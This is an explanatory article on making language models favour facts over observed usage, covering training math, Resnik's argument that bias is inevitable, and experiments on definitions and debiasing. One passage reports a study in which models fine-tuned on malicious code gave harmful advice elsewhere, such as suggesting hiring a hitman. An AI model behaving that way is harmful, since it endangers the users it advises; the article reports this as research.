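# Training language models to favour facts over observed usage

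## What a language model is trained to do, and the proposal to change it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and a chatbot uses those probabilities to write its answers one word at a time. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust it until it predicts that writing well. The model learns that dogs bark and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*, but it also learns the mistakes, rumours and prejudices in the writing, because the training does not check whether the writing is true.

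One proposal is to change training so that language models favour facts over observed usage, which is the distribution of words and claims in the text they learn from. Philip Resnik, a professor of linguistics at the University of Maryland, makes one version of it in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025). He argues that harmful biases are an inevitable consequence of the way developers currently design these models, and he proposes giving meaning and factuality a special standing in learning. How to do this depends on what current training rewards, which fairly simple mathematics can describe.

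### Next-token prediction

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates next-token prediction with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The loss, or penalty, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the text. If that token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and if it is "the", the loss is 1.11. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

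The textbook calls the next word in the corpus the "correct" answer. In this procedure, "correct" means only that the word matches the text, so if the text continues "Bats are" with "blind", the correct answer is "blind".

Averaged over a large body of text, the loss is the cross-entropy between the text and the model:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Here p(x) is the share of cases in which the text continues with x, and q(x) is the model's probability for x. The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

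H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The first part, H(p), is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. The other part, D(p ‖ q), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence, or relative entropy), the extra loss that comes from predicting with q when the text follows p. It is never negative and is zero only when q and p are identical, so a model gets the best possible score only by matching the text's distribution exactly. Resnik builds on this point, arguing that a language model's quality is, by definition, its fidelity to the distribution of the language. Nobody knows that distribution directly, so developers measure cross-entropy on a very large sample of text.

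### Bats

A made-up case shows what this means for a false belief that many people share. Suppose that 100 texts say something about the eyesight of bats. Seventy say that bats are blind, and 30 say, correctly, that they are not. Let q be the probability that the model gives to the true claim. The average loss is

−(0.70 ln(1 − q) + 0.30 ln q)

and setting its derivative to zero gives q = 0.30.

| Probability given to the true claim | Average loss (nats) | Excess over the minimum (KL divergence) |
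|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 1.64 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 3.23 | 2.62 |

A model that gives the truth a probability of 0.99 has more than five times the loss of one that gives it 0.30. Almost all of the first model's loss comes from the 70 false texts, each of which adds −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats. On each of the 30 true texts, its loss is only about 1.2 nats lower than the second model's. Raising the probability above 0.30 always increases the total loss.

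The figure of 0.30 holds for a context that gives no clue to the kind of text the model is predicting, and real contexts usually give some. In a zoology paper the true claim may be the likelier continuation, and a model that can distinguish a zoology paper from a collection of proverbs will predict both better. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives some evidence that falsehoods cluster within documents. In a corpus of annotated news articles, about 2.1% of event mentions were labelled "certain-false", and pairs of such mentions appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is indirect, since the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, which isn't quite the same as whether the author got something wrong. Where falsehoods do cluster, a model can lower its loss by tracking whether the current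 document is reliable, but that includes predicting more falsehoods when the document is unreliable.

Real networks also don't copy frequencies perfectly, and their deviations may favour the truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models and 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared in the training text once with a correct solution and once with an error. A model that only copied frequencies would split its probability evenly between the two. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters put 59.0% on the correct solution, measured against every wrong answer the error generator could have produced. Smaller models showed no such preference. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, no size of model tested preferred the correct solution, which received 43.5% to 48.8% (it fell below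 half because the wrong answers were slightly shorter). In models of up to about 3 billion parameters, making the choice of wrong answer follow a learnable pattern moved the correct solution's share from 5 percentage points above an even split to 7 below.

This is a single preprint about arithmetic and algebra, and models favoured the truth over one of its single-rule errors, for reasons Krestnikov couldn't identify. Still, popular misconceptions look much more like the consistent errors than the random ones, since people who are wrong about bats, for example, nearly all make the same mistake.

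### Factuality, honesty and faithfulness

Factuality is agreement between a model's statements and what some source of evidence shows about the world. People often use the same word for two related ideas. Honesty is saying what one believes, and faithfulness is agreement with a particular document, such as an article the model has to summarise.

A statement can be faithful to its source, or honest, without being true. If a model summarises an old natural history that describes bats as blind, the sentence "bats are blind" is faithful to the source but false. A person who sincerely thinks that bats are blind and says so is honest but mistaken. (Whether a language model has beliefs in any full sense is disputed, but it is enough for this distinction to matter that a model's internal state can encode one answer while its output gives another.) A method can therefore improve faithfulness, honesty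 or truth without improving the other two. A model that sticks closely to its source documents repeats their errors, and a perfectly honest model that learned about bats from the 100 texts would report the misinformation it had learned.

### Two things called bias

"Bias" causes more confusion, because researchers on two quite different problems both describe their work as "debiasing".

Social bias is a learned tendency to treat or describe people by group in ways that we judge unacceptable. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a model may come to associate professors only with male pronouns if "The professor said that he" appears often in its training text. Frequency bias is a tendency to give the answer that is common in the training text instead of the correct one. The bats model has this bias, which in its case has nothing to do with groups of people. The word "bias" on its own is best kept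 for social bias.

Frequency bias and social bias overlap when a stereotype is both common and false. They differ when a generalisation about a group is statistically accurate but, as Resnik points out, still an unacceptable basis for judging an individual. Better facts would correct the frequency bias in the first case but might not change the social bias in the second. A paper that reports successful debiasing may therefore provide no evidence about prejudice, so readers have to check which bias it measured.

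Resnik himself starts from a broader sense that carries no blame: bias as predisposition, whatever inclines a system towards an output before it considers the case at hand. He measures it with the KL divergence. Take the probabilities P(o | a) that a system gives to outputs o for a particular input a, take the probabilities P(o) that it gives when one ignores the input, and invert the divergence between them:

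B = 1 / D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o))

A system that answers the same way regardless of the question has a divergence of zero, and so an infinite bias. For harmful bias, Resnik compares the system's outputs with those it would produce if its representation of the input left out information it ought not to use, such as a protected demographic category. He inverts the divergence here as well, which looks like a slip, because a system that already ignored the forbidden information would then get an infinite harmful bias score. The plain divergence fits his description better. The formula depends on a list of what a system ought not to use, and Resnik acknowledges that drawing up that list is a moral judgement.

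### Pretraining and post-training

Next-token prediction on general text, called pretraining, is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Post-training is everything afterwards that shapes how the model answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three kinds. Instruction tuning continues next-token prediction on examples of requests and good responses. Preference tuning pushes the model towards answers that people like better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reinforces answers that pass an automatic check, such as a correct solution to a mathematical problem.

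Lambert's example is a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, continues with George W. Bush and then moves on to the governorship of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both outputs contain the correct name, and in Lambert's account, preference tuning is largely about style.

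The classic form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a score, and then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. An earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives the quantity to maximise, on average over prompts and answers, as

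r(x, o) − β D(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, o) is the reward for answer o to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model (a frozen copy of the starting point), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence appears again, now as a brake. Without it, a model that chases rewards from a fairly small set of preferences typically forgets what it learned in pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists the symptoms of going too far: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and reasoning that reads well and arrives at wildly wrong answers. Most RLHF implementations still use the penalty as of 2026, although Lambert, in *Course on RLHF and post-training*, notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped it when the reward came from an automatic check.

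The KL divergence is not symmetric, and pretraining and the RLHF penalty use it in opposite directions. Pretraining penalises a model for giving low probability to text that appears in the data. The RLHF penalty applies when the new model produces text to which the old model gave low probability. In the bats example, observed usage therefore persists into post-training. The RLHF objective is maximised exactly when each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). If the true claim starts at 0.30, and the reward is 1 for the truth and 0 for the falsehood, its probability rises only to 0.54 when β is 1, but above 0.999 when β is 0.1. If the pretrained model had given the true claim a probability of exactly zero, no finite reward could raise it.

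Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same goal without a reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred (w) and one rejected (l), and minimises

−ln σ( β ln[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The effect is to raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with the reference model π₀ built into the formula as an anchor. Jurafsky and Martin put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1.

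Neither method inherently favours true answers. In one pair that the textbook adapts from a public dataset, someone asks whether garlic helps with colds. The preferred answer is that it can help but may make you stink; the rejected one is that garlic might be one of the best natural antibiotics. The choice records which reply a person liked better and doesn't establish whether garlic helps. But the same mathematics would work just as well on pairs in which the preferred answer is the one the evidence supports.

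### The proposal

Resnik gave his proposal its best-known wording in a Maryland Today interview, *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says*, which the university's institute for advanced computer studies reposted in September 2025 (UMIACS, 2025). He complained that developers fix each offensive output as a separate fault and then see another appear elsewhere, because a system that learns from usage alone cannot distinguish what "nurse" means from what people tend to write about nurses. As one possible remedy, he suggested changing how models learn so that "notions like meaning and factuality have a privileged status" and the models no longer depend on observational clues alone. He said he doesn't think a fundamental change is very likely, given how much money is tied up in the current approach.

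Resnik proposes a direction but no algorithm, and writes that the paper is "not about proposing specific solutions". As a starting point, he suggests building systems that keep a word's conventional meaning separate from the meaning it conveys in a particular context. He rules out a return to hand-written definitions and catalogues of knowledge as the whole basis of AI. He grants that models built along the lines he suggests might be less useful, at least for a time.

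The wording leaves open whether "privileged" means that a fact overrides usage whenever the two conflict, or only that it counts for somewhat more. Privileging meaning is also different from privileging factuality. A word's conventional meaning is what it means in every context, as "bat" (the animal) means a flying mammal. The fact that bats can see is contingent and not part of that definition, so a model could have every definition right and still be wrong about whether bats can see.

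Truth or meaning could take priority at five places in the making of a model:

- Word meanings. Definitions could fix what a word stands for, whatever company it keeps in the text. This would do little for the bats, since the definition leaves their eyesight open.
- Structured knowledge. A knowledge graph is a database of facts in the form of triples: subject, relation, object. A triple that records bats as sighted is a single entry, and its standing doesn't depend on how many web pages deny it.
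- The training text. Developers can remove, label or rewrite false passages before pretraining begins. If they dropped 50 of the 70 false texts about bats, the best-scoring probability for the true claim would double to 0.60 with the loss function unchanged. They would first have to find out which texts were false.
- The pretraining loss. Here the text stays as it is, and the cost of a prediction changes. A loss that counted every true text seven times would move the optimum for the bats from 0.30 to 0.75.
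- Later rewards. Post-training can check whole answers against evidence and reinforce the ones that hold up, through RLHF-style rewards or through DPO pairs, with β limiting how far the model moves from what it learned in pretraining.

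## The argument that usage alone cannot separate knowledge from prejudice

The case for giving facts a special standing depends on the claim that nothing in the distribution of human writing separates what a word means from what people tend to assume about the things it refers to. Resnik makes this claim in a position paper published in *Computational Linguistics* in September 2025. A language model approximates that distribution, and to do this well it has to capture much of what lies behind the writing, including people's prejudices as well as their knowledge. Resnik argues that later training can't fix the problem, because developers keep the corrected model close to the pretrained one. He concludes that harmful bias is inevitable in current models.

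The claim that models approximate text is true almost by definition. The argument's other claims are more open to dispute, especially the one about meaning, which researchers can partly test.

### What lies behind the text

Resnik writes a language model as a joint distribution Pr(x, w), where w is the observable words and x is the hidden events that led to them. In a hidden Markov model, an older kind of language model, x is a sequence of hidden states, each of which emits a word. In human writing, x is whatever goes on in the writer's head. A model could in principle match the distribution of w with a completely different x, but Resnik would find it "shocking" if a model that approximates human text as well as current ones do hadn't also picked up important parts of the human x.

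He points out that many researchers already assume this. Cognitive scientists look for correlations between the structure inside language models and the way people process language. In a well-known thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), an octopus taps an undersea cable and sees every word that two people exchange, but never the world they share. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus could never learn what the words mean. Anyone who thinks it could accepts that a learner can recover what is in people's heads from their words alone.

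Such a learner would also recover the unpleasant parts of Resnik's x. Besides grammar and an everyday grasp of physics, x contains gender and racial stereotypes, extreme nationalism, and a habit of treating misinformation as equal to fact. Resnik quotes a 2017 finding by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan that text contains "recoverable and accurate imprints of our historic biases", which range from harmless attitudes towards flowers and insects to problematic ones about race and gender. One anonymous reviewer thought he was unjustifiably pessimistic about human thought, but the argument requires only that some of what people think is prejudiced and that it affects what they write.

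### Three sentences about nurses

Resnik uses three statements about nurses, all true in the United States today, to show why a model can't separate good content from bad.

| Statement | Why it is true | Is it acceptable to use in judging someone? |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse is a kind of healthcare worker | It is part of what the word means | Yes |
| A nurse is likely to wear blue clothing at work | It happens to be so at present | Yes |
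| A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion | It happens to be so at present | In many contexts, no |

Calling someone a nurse while denying that they work in healthcare is a contradiction, though Resnik sets aside cases such as nurses on medical leave. Nurses' blue clothing could change tomorrow without changing what a nurse is, and nobody minds if a person or a machine uses it as a clue. The association between nurses and dresses could change in the same way, but a party guest who sees a woman in a dress and a man in a suit, and assumes the woman is more likely to be a nurse, has done something wrong, even if the statistics support his guess.

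In a large body of text, "nurse" appears far more often near "hospital" than near "theater" because of what the word means. It also appears far more often near "she" and "her" because of who currently does the job and what society expects of women. A system that learns only from which words occur together receives both patterns as the same kind of observation. Resnik says current models therefore have "no basis for distinguishing" among the three statements.

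Resnik traces the problem to the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. As the linguist J. R. Firth famously wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." In Resnik's view, people who build language models are committed to a hard-core version of the hypothesis, in which a word's meaning simply is its distribution. He finds the early distributionalists more moderate. Zellig Harris, who turned the approach into a theory of language in the 1950s, wrote of relations between words that "correlate with some aspect of meaning", which leaves room for other sources of meaning, and Resnik does not object to treating distribution as one source among several.

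The sentence about the dress drew objections as soon as the preprint appeared. In a comment on *Stochastic parrots extended*, a June 2024 Language Log post, one reader asked how an assumption could be inappropriate if the statistics justify it. He imagined a party of nurses and surgeons and cited British figures showing that women make up 91% of nurses and midwives and that male consultant surgeons outnumber female ones by about eight to one. If the party had equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, those figures would imply that about 89% of the women there were nurses.

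Resnik replied in the comments, cautioning that he hadn't finished thinking about it. He assumed everyone agrees that statistics can't establish what is true of an individual, but conceded that what is *likely* to be true is a subtler matter. His example was a bank that refuses a loan solely because the applicant belongs to a group that defaults more often, which he considered unacceptable even if the statistic is right. The bank treats everything else it knows about the applicant as irrelevant when it uses Pr(X | G), the probability of default given the group, instead of Pr(X | G, A, B, C), which also takes those other facts into account.

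Suppose that half of the surgeons at the party, but only 1% of the nurses, mention an operation they performed that morning. Nurses make up 89% of all the women there, but only about 14% of the women who mention an operation. A guest who assumed from the dress that each of these women was a nurse would be wrong in about 86% of cases.

This explains what is wrong with judging someone by group alone, but not why the group should be ignored once everything else is known. Another commenter asked why it is fine to judge people by group when the group is people who wear blue, but not when it is some other group. He suspected that people learn such taboos from their culture and that a machine could not learn them from any amount of data. This claim is stronger than Resnik needs, and it is doubtful because people also write a great deal about what it is rude to assume.

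### The formula for harmful bias

Resnik's general formula for bias, B = 1 / D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o)), measures how little a system's output depends on its input. For harmful bias, Resnik replaces the two distributions:

B_h = 1 / D( P(o | r_f(a)) ‖ P(o | r_n(a)) )

Here r_f(a) is the system's full representation of the input a, and r_n(a) is the same representation without any information that it would be unacceptable to use. D is the KL divergence, as before.

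A made-up example shows that the inversion gets the score backwards. Suppose a system guesses whether a party guest is a nurse, and says "nurse" with probability 0.50 when it has no information about gender. If that information raises the probability to 0.80, the divergence is 0.19 and B_h is about 5. If it raises the probability only to 0.55, the divergence is 0.005 and B_h is about 200. The system that relies less on gender gets a harmful bias score almost 40 times as high. Resnik's preprint has the inverted formula, and the journal version prints it unchanged. He also writes there that any useful function will have bias in the general sense, since a function that ignores its inputs is useless. This would make more sense if bias were the plain divergence, which grows as the output depends more on the input.

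His argument doesn't depend on the formula, and he doesn't offer it as definitive, but it sets a stricter standard than his reply about the bank. A lender who weighed the applicant's group together with income, savings and payment history would meet the standard in the reply, which only requires that nothing about the person be left out, but not the one set by the corrected formula, because r_n(a) leaves out the group. The formula is also hard to apply to a real model. Computing r_n(a) requires removing gender from the model's representation and leaving everything else in place, and if Resnik is right about how models learn, nobody knows how to do this.

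### Correction after pretraining

Resnik points out that a model can generalise by connecting words that rarely appear together. *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae seldom occur in the same text, but both often occur near "outnumbered", because Victor Hugo's novel centres on a small rebellion against a large army and 300 Spartans faced a vast Persian army at Thermopylae. A model can therefore learn that the two have something in common. Large models build further connections on top of these, and Resnik thinks most of their power comes from doing so. A stereotype learned this way has no single location from which a developer could delete it.

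He then turns to RLHF, developers' main method for discouraging biased answers. It replaces the biases of the many people who wrote the training text with those of a much smaller group of raters, whom the developers choose and instruct. These raters must decide what is offensive, which depends on who is speaking to whom. Standards also change, sometimes faster than developers release models. People in the 1930s looked down on anyone who wore glasses, and the COVID-19 pandemic changed the norms about shaking hands within weeks. Finally, RLHF's KL penalty keeps the new model close to the one it was trained from.

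The point about the penalty is weaker than it looks. In the bats example, the reward made the true claim almost certain when the penalty was light, and some developers use no penalty at all. Training can therefore remove a prejudice that the reward reliably detects. Prejudice that nobody thought to test for is the harder problem, and the evidence Resnik cites is mostly about that.

Resnik's main example is work by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) on covert racism. As he reports it, models that developers had trained to avoid bias described African Americans positively when the subject came up openly, using words such as "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". The same models showed prejudice against people based on their dialect. Training on human feedback had widened the gap between the overt and covert stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues write that this training "obscures the racism on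 the surface" and leaves the deeper stereotypes unaffected. The study is evidence that a model can answer direct questions politely and still be prejudiced. It is weaker evidence about the consequences of that prejudice because, as Resnik notes, that part of its case relies partly on a hypothetical experiment.

Resnik also cites Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned models to write malicious computer code and found that the models then gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to software. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, one such model suggested hiring a hitman. The result shows that training on one narrow task can change a model's behaviour on unrelated ones, though it is not evidence about social bias. Resnik compares the whole enterprise to squeezing a balloon, which bulges in one place when someone presses on another.

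### Wings and passengers

The claim that models have no basis for telling a definition from a generalisation is true if it means that next-token prediction doesn't reward a model for knowing *why* two words go together. But it doesn't follow that a trained model contains no trace of the difference. Stephen Downes, a Canadian blogger, wrote in a short note on the argument that the claim was "not so clear" to him. The argument itself contains a good reason for doubt. If models capture much of what is in people's heads, and people have a firm sense of what it takes to be a nurse, then models ought to capture some of that sense too.

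Ordinary text does contain clues that help separate stereotypes from definitions. Writers use the familiar phrase "male nurse" because readers would otherwise picture a woman, but the phrase is not a contradiction. It is therefore evidence both that the stereotype exists and that being a woman is not part of the definition of a nurse. "Healthcare nurse" would sound odd because the definition already includes working in healthcare. Whether models use such clues has to be tested experimentally.

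Psychologists have a test that comes close. They call a property principled if things have it by virtue of being the kind of thing they are, and statistical if it merely happens to be common among them. Airplanes have wings in principle, while "airplanes have passengers" is only generally true. The psychologist Sandeep Prasada and others have argued that people can't learn this difference by association, because the two sentences have the same form. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics*, tested whether language models can. (They first presented the study at a conference in 2024, so its models are old.)

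They collected 208 such statements about objects, animals and people, and 84 native English speakers rated them from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, which fell only to 2.6 when the sentence said that airplanes have wings *because* they are airplanes. With the same change, "airplanes have passengers" fell from 1.8 to 0.6. People also rated each property's prevalence, or how common it is among things of that kind. These ratings matter because principled properties tend to be more common, so a model could appear to distinguish them from other properties while tracking only frequency.

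Six small language models seem to have tracked how common a property is more than whether it is principled. Hu and colleagues tested BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT and GPT-2, none with more than 125 million parameters. They compared each model's internal vector for a thing, such as "airplanes", with its vector for a property, such as "have wings". In all six, principled properties lay closer to the thing than statistical ones did, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for prevalence.

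They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the questions directly, as they had with people, and averaged 15 answers to each. With prevalence controlled, GPT-4's ratings clearly predicted which properties were principled (t = 5.18), while GPT-3.5's barely did (t = 2.05, where about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance). GPT-4's ratings also correlated more strongly with human judgements across items (0.61) than those of GPT-3.5 (0.49) or the BERT family (0.21 to 0.28).

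The experiment can't establish that a system can learn the difference from language alone, though Hu and colleagues regard GPT-4's success as proof in principle. They measured the small models by their vectors and the large ones by their answers, so some of the improvement may come from the change of method. GPT-4 had also been trained on human feedback after pretraining, and the experiment can't show which stage was responsible for its success.

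Newer models have given similar results. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 84 statements from Prasada's research. The latest model was Gemini-3.8-Flash, from September 2026. The models rated how characteristic each property was of its kind, again from −3 to +3. All twelve rated the principled properties higher than the rest, by about 1 to 5 points.

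The hardest comparison is between a principled property that only a minority have, as in "ducks lay eggs" (most ducks are male or too young), and a statistical one that the majority have, as in "cars have radios". A model that relied on frequency would rate the statistical property as more characteristic. With prevalence controlled, seven of the twelve models rated the principled property significantly more characteristic. The margin was above 3 points for Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, the only two that reason before they answer. Size doesn't seem to be the deciding factor, since Llama-3.1-70B leaned towards the statistical property while Mistral-7B, a tenth of its size, favoured the principled one.

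The statement "Canadians are right-handed" is fairly similar to the nurse examples. It is true of most Canadians, but people reject it as a description of them. Most of the larger models rejected it too, and nearly all the models rated right-handedness as uncharacteristic of Canadians. More generally, the models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they judged accurate, so they don't treat every true generalisation as a good one.

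These results also have weaknesses. The prompt explained the difference between characteristic and merely common properties before asking about it, which makes the task easier. The statements have been in print since 2013 and may well be in the models' training text. And Resnik wouldn't accept answers to direct questions as evidence anyway, because of what Hofmann and colleagues found.

Abassy and colleagues also looked inside six of the models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and these results are harder for him to set aside. In each model's hidden states (the vectors of numbers it computes as it reads), they found a direction that corresponded to how characteristic a property is, with prevalence and four other factors held constant. They then pushed the hidden state along that direction while the model rated whether a statement was acceptable. The rating rose in every model, by 0.18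 to 1.52 points per unit of push, while a push of the same size in a random direction changed it by at most 0.11. So these models represent something like the difference between principled and common properties, separately from frequency, and it can affect their judgements. The experiment doesn't show whether they use it when nobody is asking them to judge a generalisation.

All six models had been through instruction tuning, so pretraining may not fully explain their performance. Another measurement hints at this. Abassy and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to a property after the name of the kind, and these probabilities agreed with human ratings less well than the models' answers did. They suggest that the probabilities also reflect the length and frequency of the words, and how often people write such sentences. The probabilities that pretraining optimises therefore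 still mix usage with judgement, even in a model that can give a better answer when asked.

Even a model with a perfect score on these tests would separate only the healthcare sentence from the other two. The sentences about blue clothing and the dress are both statistical, and a moral judgement about how to treat people distinguishes them. People also have opinions about what is characteristic of women, immigrants or professors, just as they do about ducks, and some prejudice consists in taking a stereotype for part of a group's nature. A model that has learned what people consider principled might learn those opinions too, a risk that neither study addresses. Hu and colleagues included "professors are absent-minded" among their statements but didn't analyse statements about people separately. Abassy and colleagues left social groups for future work, noting that overgeneralisation may do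 the most harm there.

### Proofs about neighbouring questions

A mathematical proof could settle what such experiments leave open. Several proofs exist on related questions. In the oldest, from 1967, E. Mark Gold showed that a learner can't in general be sure of finding the right grammar from grammatical sentences alone. Language models have the easier task of learning a probability distribution over sentences.

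Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask how much of a speaker's meaning anyone could recover from the words alone. A speaker intends a meaning M in a context C, and produces an utterance U. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the words splits into two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The term H(M | U, C) is the ambiguity that remains even for a listener who knows the context, and is usually small, because people mostly understand each other. The other term, I(M; C | U), is what the context adds to the words. If there is a finite number |M| of possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from any representation of the words satisfies

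p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If there are four possible meanings and the words leave them all equally likely, the formula gives p = 1/4, so nobody can do better than guess. No amount of training text helps, because the limit comes from the language and not from the learner.

They checked the limit on Mandarin, in which speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can work out. After dinner with a friend, a speaker can ask, in effect, "have chewing gum?" and the friend will understand "you". Speakers dropped the pronoun in 20.3% of about 900,000 lines of television subtitles. In theory, the words alone could identify the pronoun at most about 93% of the time. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85% of the time. Representations from six models, three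 of which had also learned from images, did not do much better.

This result has less to do with nurses than its title suggests. Cheng and Cotterell take an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to a colleague. The word conventionally means a slab, but the builder means "bring me the slab". Their theorem is about what the builder means, and they deliberately leave out the conventional meaning, which Resnik wants to protect. They also count the earlier conversation as context, and a language model normally has access to the earlier text.

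A result by Merrill and colleagues (2021) concerns something closer to conventional meaning. In Cheng and Cotterell's summary, there are languages in which even a perfect learner with unlimited text could not work out which expressions mean the same thing. This shows that text doesn't guarantee knowledge of meaning in every possible language, but a learner could still learn from English text that nurses work in healthcare.

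Resnik suggests that Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, and How to Get (Evidential) Closure*, might offer a route to a proof about bias. Bouyamourn traces hallucination, the production of unfounded claims, to the fact that nothing restricts a model's output to claims for which it has evidence. To satisfy that restriction, every output of a text-only model would have to be synonymous with something in a validated set of evidence. Bouyamourn proposes a procedure, Learn-Babble-Prune, that rejects any output that fails this test. Resnik conjectures that the proof might extend to harmful bias because factuality and conventional meaning are closely related. The dress sentence is an obstacle, though, because it is true and anyone could supply the evidence for it, and a proof that models must sometimes make unsupported claims would reveal little about the harm that supported claims can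 do.

### Resnik's replies

Resnik ends his paper by answering readers of earlier drafts, and the most important exchange is about whether models might have discovered the relevant distinctions after all. He concedes that his paper "does not provide a proof" that they haven't. He believes his argument is strong enough that the other side must now produce a convincing counter-argument or valid evidence, and he doesn't count asking a model to draw the distinctions as valid. It is reasonable to distrust what models say about themselves, but that objection doesn't apply to evidence from hidden states, and the available evidence of that kind counts somewhat against him on definitions. The experiments with airplanes and ducks don't affect his position on the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable generalisations.

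He says that test results alone shouldn't be enough to change his mind. Doctors who use a new cancer immunotherapy know to watch for autoimmune disease because they understand how the treatment works. Nobody understands language models well enough to know what problems to watch for. He would prefer models with some interpretable structure that would let a developer specify that inferences about one thing must not rely on information about another. A rule for the party might be that guesses about a guest's job must not rely on gender.

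Several critics asked whether the harm is real. Resnik was surprised by the question, and also by how few systematic studies of harm existed outside the laboratory. He answers that signs of possible harm in early studies are often enough to delay a new drug, and that even toaster ovens sold in America carry safety labels. This argument supports caution but doesn't supply the missing evidence.

Other readers found the thesis too obvious to need stating, since no person or machine is free of a particular perspective. Resnik has some sympathy with them, and agrees that developers should be explicit about the moral judgements they make. He has less sympathy for the reply that people are biased too. Society has long experience of human prejudice and of ways to counter it, but very little of what goes on inside a language model. Developers can also change a model's design.

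He accepts that his conclusion depends on how developers currently build models. He assumes that they train a single general-purpose model on a huge, unsystematic sample of human writing, with no evidence from outside the text. If that changes, he says, his view that bias is inevitable could change too. Some of it has already changed, because, as Cheng and Cotterell observe, the most capable models no longer learn from text alone. Another change he mentions is training on selected material that might carry less bias.

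## Giving word meanings priority: dictionaries and definitions

A dictionary definition of "nurse" includes caring for the sick, but usually nothing about dresses. The most literal version of Resnik's proposal would give such definitions priority over evidence from the words that tend to appear near a word in text. Researchers tried something close to this years before he suggested it, mainly on word embeddings, which are older and simpler than today's language models.

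A word embedding is a list of numbers, often 300, that gives a word a position in space. Training moves words closer together when they appear in similar contexts.

In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that one popular set of embeddings completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They corrected this by finding the direction in the embedding space that separates "he" from "she" and removing it from words that ought to be neutral. This method requires a list of gendered words, and further lists for race, age and every other bias. To avoid such lists, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Dictionary-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, used a dictionary as a guide to what an embedding should keep, assuming that definitions are free of prejudice.

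### How dictionary-based debiasing works

The dictionary was WordNet, a database of English word senses with a short definition, or gloss, for each. Kaneko and Bollegala turned each word's gloss into a vector s by averaging the embeddings of the words in it, with more weight on rare words, and subtracting a component that the glosses share. They then trained a small neural network, the encoder E, to turn a word's original vector w into a debiased vector E(w) of the same size. The training minimises three terms:

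J_c = ‖w − D_c(E(w))‖²

J_d = ‖s − D_d(E(w))‖²

J_a = (E(φ) · E(w))²

D_c and D_d are decoders, networks that try to recover the original vector and the gloss vector from the debiased one. The first term is small when the debiased vector preserves what the original contained, and the second when it agrees with the definition. In the third, φ is what remains of the word's vector after one subtracts the part that points the same way as the gloss:

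φ = w − (w · ŝ) ŝ

where ŝ is s scaled to length one. Minimising J_a pushes the debiased vector to have nothing in common with this remainder, which is where Kaneko and Bollegala expect the prejudice to be.

Kaneko and Bollegala use a total loss of αJ_c + βJ_d + γJ_a, and the best weights they found were 0.99998 for α and 0.00001 each for β and γ. These weights are less uneven than they look, because the terms have different scales. They give scale factors of 0.005, 0.269 and 21.2, and conclude that the two smaller weights still matter. But if those factors reflect the typical size of each term, J_c, which preserves the original vector, makes up about 96% of the total, and J_d, which rewards agreement with the dictionary, about 0.05%. The definition therefore only slightly adjusts the meaning learned from usage.

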